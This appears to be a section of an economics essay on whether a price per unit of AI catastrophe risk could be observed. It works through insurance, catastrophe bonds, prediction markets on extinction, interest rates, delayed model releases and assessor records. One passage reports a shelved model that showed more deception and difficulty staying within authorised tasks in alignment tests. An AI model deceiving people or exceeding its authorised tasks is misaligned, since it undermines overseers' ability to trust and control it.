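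*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for requiring the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes. It warns that the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, if the law allowed it. A premium paid to a captive moves money within one company, so it would not reflect an outsider's estimate of the risk.

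Competition can also bias premiums downward. In an example from *Secondary Risk Markets*, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera and needs someone to guarantee it. Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will break it and charges her $51. Carol thinks the chance is 9 percent, but she cannot profit from Bob's mistake, so the observed premium reflects the most optimistic insurer. *Secondary Risk Markets* proposes requiring Bob to offer Carol a bet on the same camera, which would move the price towards $70. This might improve estimates of danger, but the premium would still not show how much of the allowance was left.

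### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high yearly return, called a coupon, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would demand an additional return of four to six times that amount because the risk is new and hard to estimate. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 percent.

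Most of that coupon compensates investors for uncertainty. If investors became more nervous and the multiple rose from four to six, the coupon would rise by 40 percent even if the danger stayed the same. The scarcity rent, growing at 5 percent a year, would take almost seven years to rise as much. An observer who saw a coupon of 12 percent could not tell whether investors expected to lose 1.7 or 2.4 percent a year.

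Investors would probably also ask for a higher return because an AI disaster would lower AI companies' share prices at the same time as the bonds lost value. The proposal treats a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices as a sign that the danger is greater than developers assume. But investors might stay away because of the risk of losing on both at once, or because they didn't trust the definition of a disaster.

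No AI catastrophe bond exists, Leung and colleagues explain, because nobody has agreed on a measurable event that should trigger payment. A model might go offline for a week without causing much insured damage, or cause great damage while working normally. Trout and colleagues doubt that trading in such bonds would pool investors' knowledge of AI risk, as some people hope, because AI companies know far more than investors and somebody would still have to assess the risk before the bond could go on sale.

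The bond market would also be small. AI Frontiers estimates that five leading companies, each paying 10 million dollars a year, could support bonds worth 350 to 500 million dollars. These bonds would cover disasters after which courts and banks still function, which they might not do after the kind of catastrophe the risk allowance concerns.

### Why bets on extinction cannot pay out

Prediction markets estimate the probability of an event from the price of a bet on it. Suppose a contract pays 100 dollars if humanity goes extinct within ten years. A buyer loses the stake if humanity survives and can't collect if humanity goes extinct, so the contract is worthless however likely extinction is.

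At a given interest rate, the price of the opposite contract, which pays only if humanity survives, doesn't depend on how likely people think extinction is. If the contract pays 100 dollars in ten years and the interest rate is 5 percent, its price will be about 61 dollars. A bank deposit of 61 dollars also grows to 100 in ten years and is equally useless after extinction, so nobody has a reason to pay less for the contract, even if they think extinction is likely.

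An insurance policy against extinction fails in the same way. An insurer could sell it for almost nothing, knowing that no customer would ever claim. If catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control, as Gan defines it, people could still be alive, but a court probably could not enforce a payment, and the money would probably buy nothing. People would therefore have to be compensated in advance. That compensation would be a charge for taking the risk, and whoever set it would already need to know the price.

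In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes selling tickets for places in a refuge in a mine, with years of food and a permanent population of about eighty. The tickets would keep their value until shortly before a catastrophe, and their price should rise when people fear a disaster that the refuge could survive. To separate this fear from ordinary demand, Hanson would also sell tickets to a matching holiday resort. A mine would offer little protection against an AI that had taken control of the world, so tickets might stay cheap even if people considered that outcome likely. One reader objected that in a real emergency those in power would confiscate the tickets.

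Markets can still work for events that people will survive, and *Secondary Risk Markets* ends by recommending bets on questions that courts or events will soon settle, such as lawsuits against AI companies. A market on serious AI accidents could help assessors estimate the danger, but it wouldn't measure the value of the last unit of risk, because a bettor needs to know only how likely an accident is, not which releases an extra unit would allow.

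### Interest rates

People who expect a catastrophe have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push interest rates up. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, puts the interest rate after inflation at roughly

impatience + yearly hazard + risk aversion × growth of consumption.

With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and a risk aversion of 1, the interest rate is 3 percent. It rises to 4 percent if people come to expect a hazard of 1 percent a year, or if they expect AI to raise growth from 2 to 3 percent, so a higher rate could be a sign of either fear or optimism. An allowance of one percentage point spread over ten years would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate, and central banks can easily move it by more than that in a single meeting.

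### Approved and delayed releases

A planner's or regulator's decisions provide better evidence than financial markets do. Every approved release should offer at least the hurdle ratio, and every rejected one should fall short of it. In the earlier example with four releases, an observer who knew only the present values and the decisions could narrow the starting price to between 180 and 185 billion dollars per point.

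The average benefit-to-risk ratio of approved releases would be misleading, because one exceptionally useful model raises it without making the allowance scarcer. Scarcity shows in the releases that were only just approved or rejected, so records of rejected releases are as important as records of approved ones. The ratios are also only as reliable as the benefit estimates, which companies have reason to exaggerate.

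A delay shows how much a company gave up for safety, but the company's loss is a poor measure of the cost to society. Suppose a company postpones a release to remove 0.02 points of risk and loses 200 million dollars of profit, so it appears to have paid 10 billion dollars per point. If rivals gain 150 million of that profit, companies as a group have lost only 50 million, or 2.5 billion per point. Customers may also lose something that isn't recorded in anyone's accounts. The delay also removes less risk than it seems to if the company keeps using the model internally.

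In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

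This delay shows that OpenAI applied a standard, but not that an allowance of risk was running out, because the stated reason concerned the model itself. A company with a fixed standard would have delayed the same model even if no other model had ever been released. Under an allowance, the decision would also depend on how much risk earlier models had used, including other companies' models, and a valuable enough model could be released with the same test results.

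A series of delays would be only slightly more informative. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A rising hurdle ratio would slow releases, but so would public pressure or model faults that were becoming harder to fix. To detect scarcity, an observer would need to see a company change its decisions because the remaining allowance had changed.

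### What assessors publish

A price per unit of risk requires a number for the risk, but no developer or outside assessor appears to publish a probability of catastrophe for each release. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. This is a personal estimate for AI as a whole, so nobody could use it to deduct each release's risk from an allowance.

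The most detailed outside reviews come from METR. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal company data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR also criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration. The estimate is useful evidence about where the danger is heading, but it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up.

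Assessors would also have to decide what to count. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the usual methods fail for frontier AI because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and damage of each. This has a precedent in terrorism insurance, where a US government programme asked insurers in 2024 what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

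### News against trend

Even with published estimates, a rise of 5 percent a year would be very hard to see, because a single correction can move the price by more than years of discounting, as the earlier example of a miscount showed. If the marginal benefit is A/h, a correction that halves the remaining allowance doubles the price, a change that would take 14 years at 5 percent a year.

New scenarios would have a similar effect. Suppose that halfway through the ten-year example, underwriters add a disaster that nobody had considered, which raises the estimated risk of all past models by 30 percent. The amount used so far rises from 0.56 to 0.73 points, and the price jumps from 101 to 164 billion dollars per point, even though the models' actual danger has not changed.

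Actual disagreements are much larger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent, about an eighth as much. High estimates among the experts and low ones among the forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100. If the planner in the example discovers that all past risks were an eighth of the recorded figures, 0.93 points of the allowance remain after five years, and the price is 48 billion dollars. If the risks were eight times the recorded figures, society has already used 4.5 points of a one-point allowance.

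A good track record wouldn't show which forecaster to believe. The same essay compares two hypothetical forecasters who both always know the true probability, but one never goes below 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

The more news changes the shadow price, the more years of data a test of Hotelling's rule needs. Suppose the price grows by 5 percent a year on average, with unpredictable yearly revisions that have a standard deviation of s. After n years, the standard error of the average growth rate is s/√n. By the usual standard of two standard errors, the trend can be distinguished from zero after about (2s/0.05)² years.

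| Typical yearly revision to the price (s) | Years needed to detect growth of 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4 |
| 10 percent | 16 |
| 20 percent | 64 |
| 30 percent | 144 |

Measuring the price every month wouldn't shorten the wait, because each month contains only a twelfth of the year's trend. The price would also usually rise by less than the average across possible histories. With yearly revisions of 30 percent, that average rises by 65 percent in ten years, but in half of the histories the price rises by about 5 percent or less, because a few very large increases raise the average. Whether the price rose over a decade would therefore be weak evidence for or against the rule.

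### Records that would permit a test

A test would first need an actual allowance, with a stated total, a fixed period and a rule for changing it. Assessors would have to record the estimated risk and benefit of every proposed release before anyone decided on it, with separate figures for step hazard and state hazard. They would have to keep the original figures after any revision, because a planner can act only on the estimates available at the time. Developers would record the cost of each possible safety measure, including those they rejected, and how much risk it would remove.

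These records would permit two tests that don't depend on a long trend. The first compares developers at the same date. Suppose two developers stop making their releases safer when further reductions in risk would cost about 500 million dollars per point, while a third continues until they cost 2 billion. Moving a hundredth of a point of safety work from the third to the others would save about 15 million dollars, so the allowance is not divided efficiently. News about the remaining allowance affects all three equally and doesn't distort the comparison, but errors in assessing a single developer do. If the third company's last measure removed four times as much risk as the assessors thought, it also cost 500 million dollars per point. The AI Futures Project's proposal would reduce this problem, since the same assessors would judge every company and their estimates would have the same weights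 each time.

The second test again judges a planner on forecasts, this time of the cost of safety work. If removing 0.01 points of risk costs a developer 5 million dollars this year and 5.5 million next year, the cost rises by 10 percent and the developer should do more of the work now.

Companies would have good reasons not to keep these records. Trout and colleagues describe how businesses sometimes suppress findings about the cause of a cyberattack to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A list of rejected safety measures, with prices, would be even more useful to a plaintiff. Trout and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting of AI incidents, like NASA's system for aviation. Cost records could be reported the same way, since researchers could compare developers without knowing their names. The records would also have to appear quickly. Insurance claims often take a year or more to affect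 premiums, and by then the models involved may be out of date.

If removing one more unit of risk cost every developer the same amount, that would show only that they all faced the same price. A tax equal to expected harm would produce the same result without any limit on total risk. Revisions to the estimated remaining allowance, which hide the trend, could help distinguish the two cases. Suppose assessors discover that past models used half of the allowance thought to remain, but don't change their view of future models. Under a binding allowance with the benefits assumed here, the amount developers are willing to pay to remove a unit of risk, minus the expected harm from that unit, should soon double. If they keep paying the same amount, they are following a standard or responding to a tax, and the limit on total risk isn't affecting their decisions.
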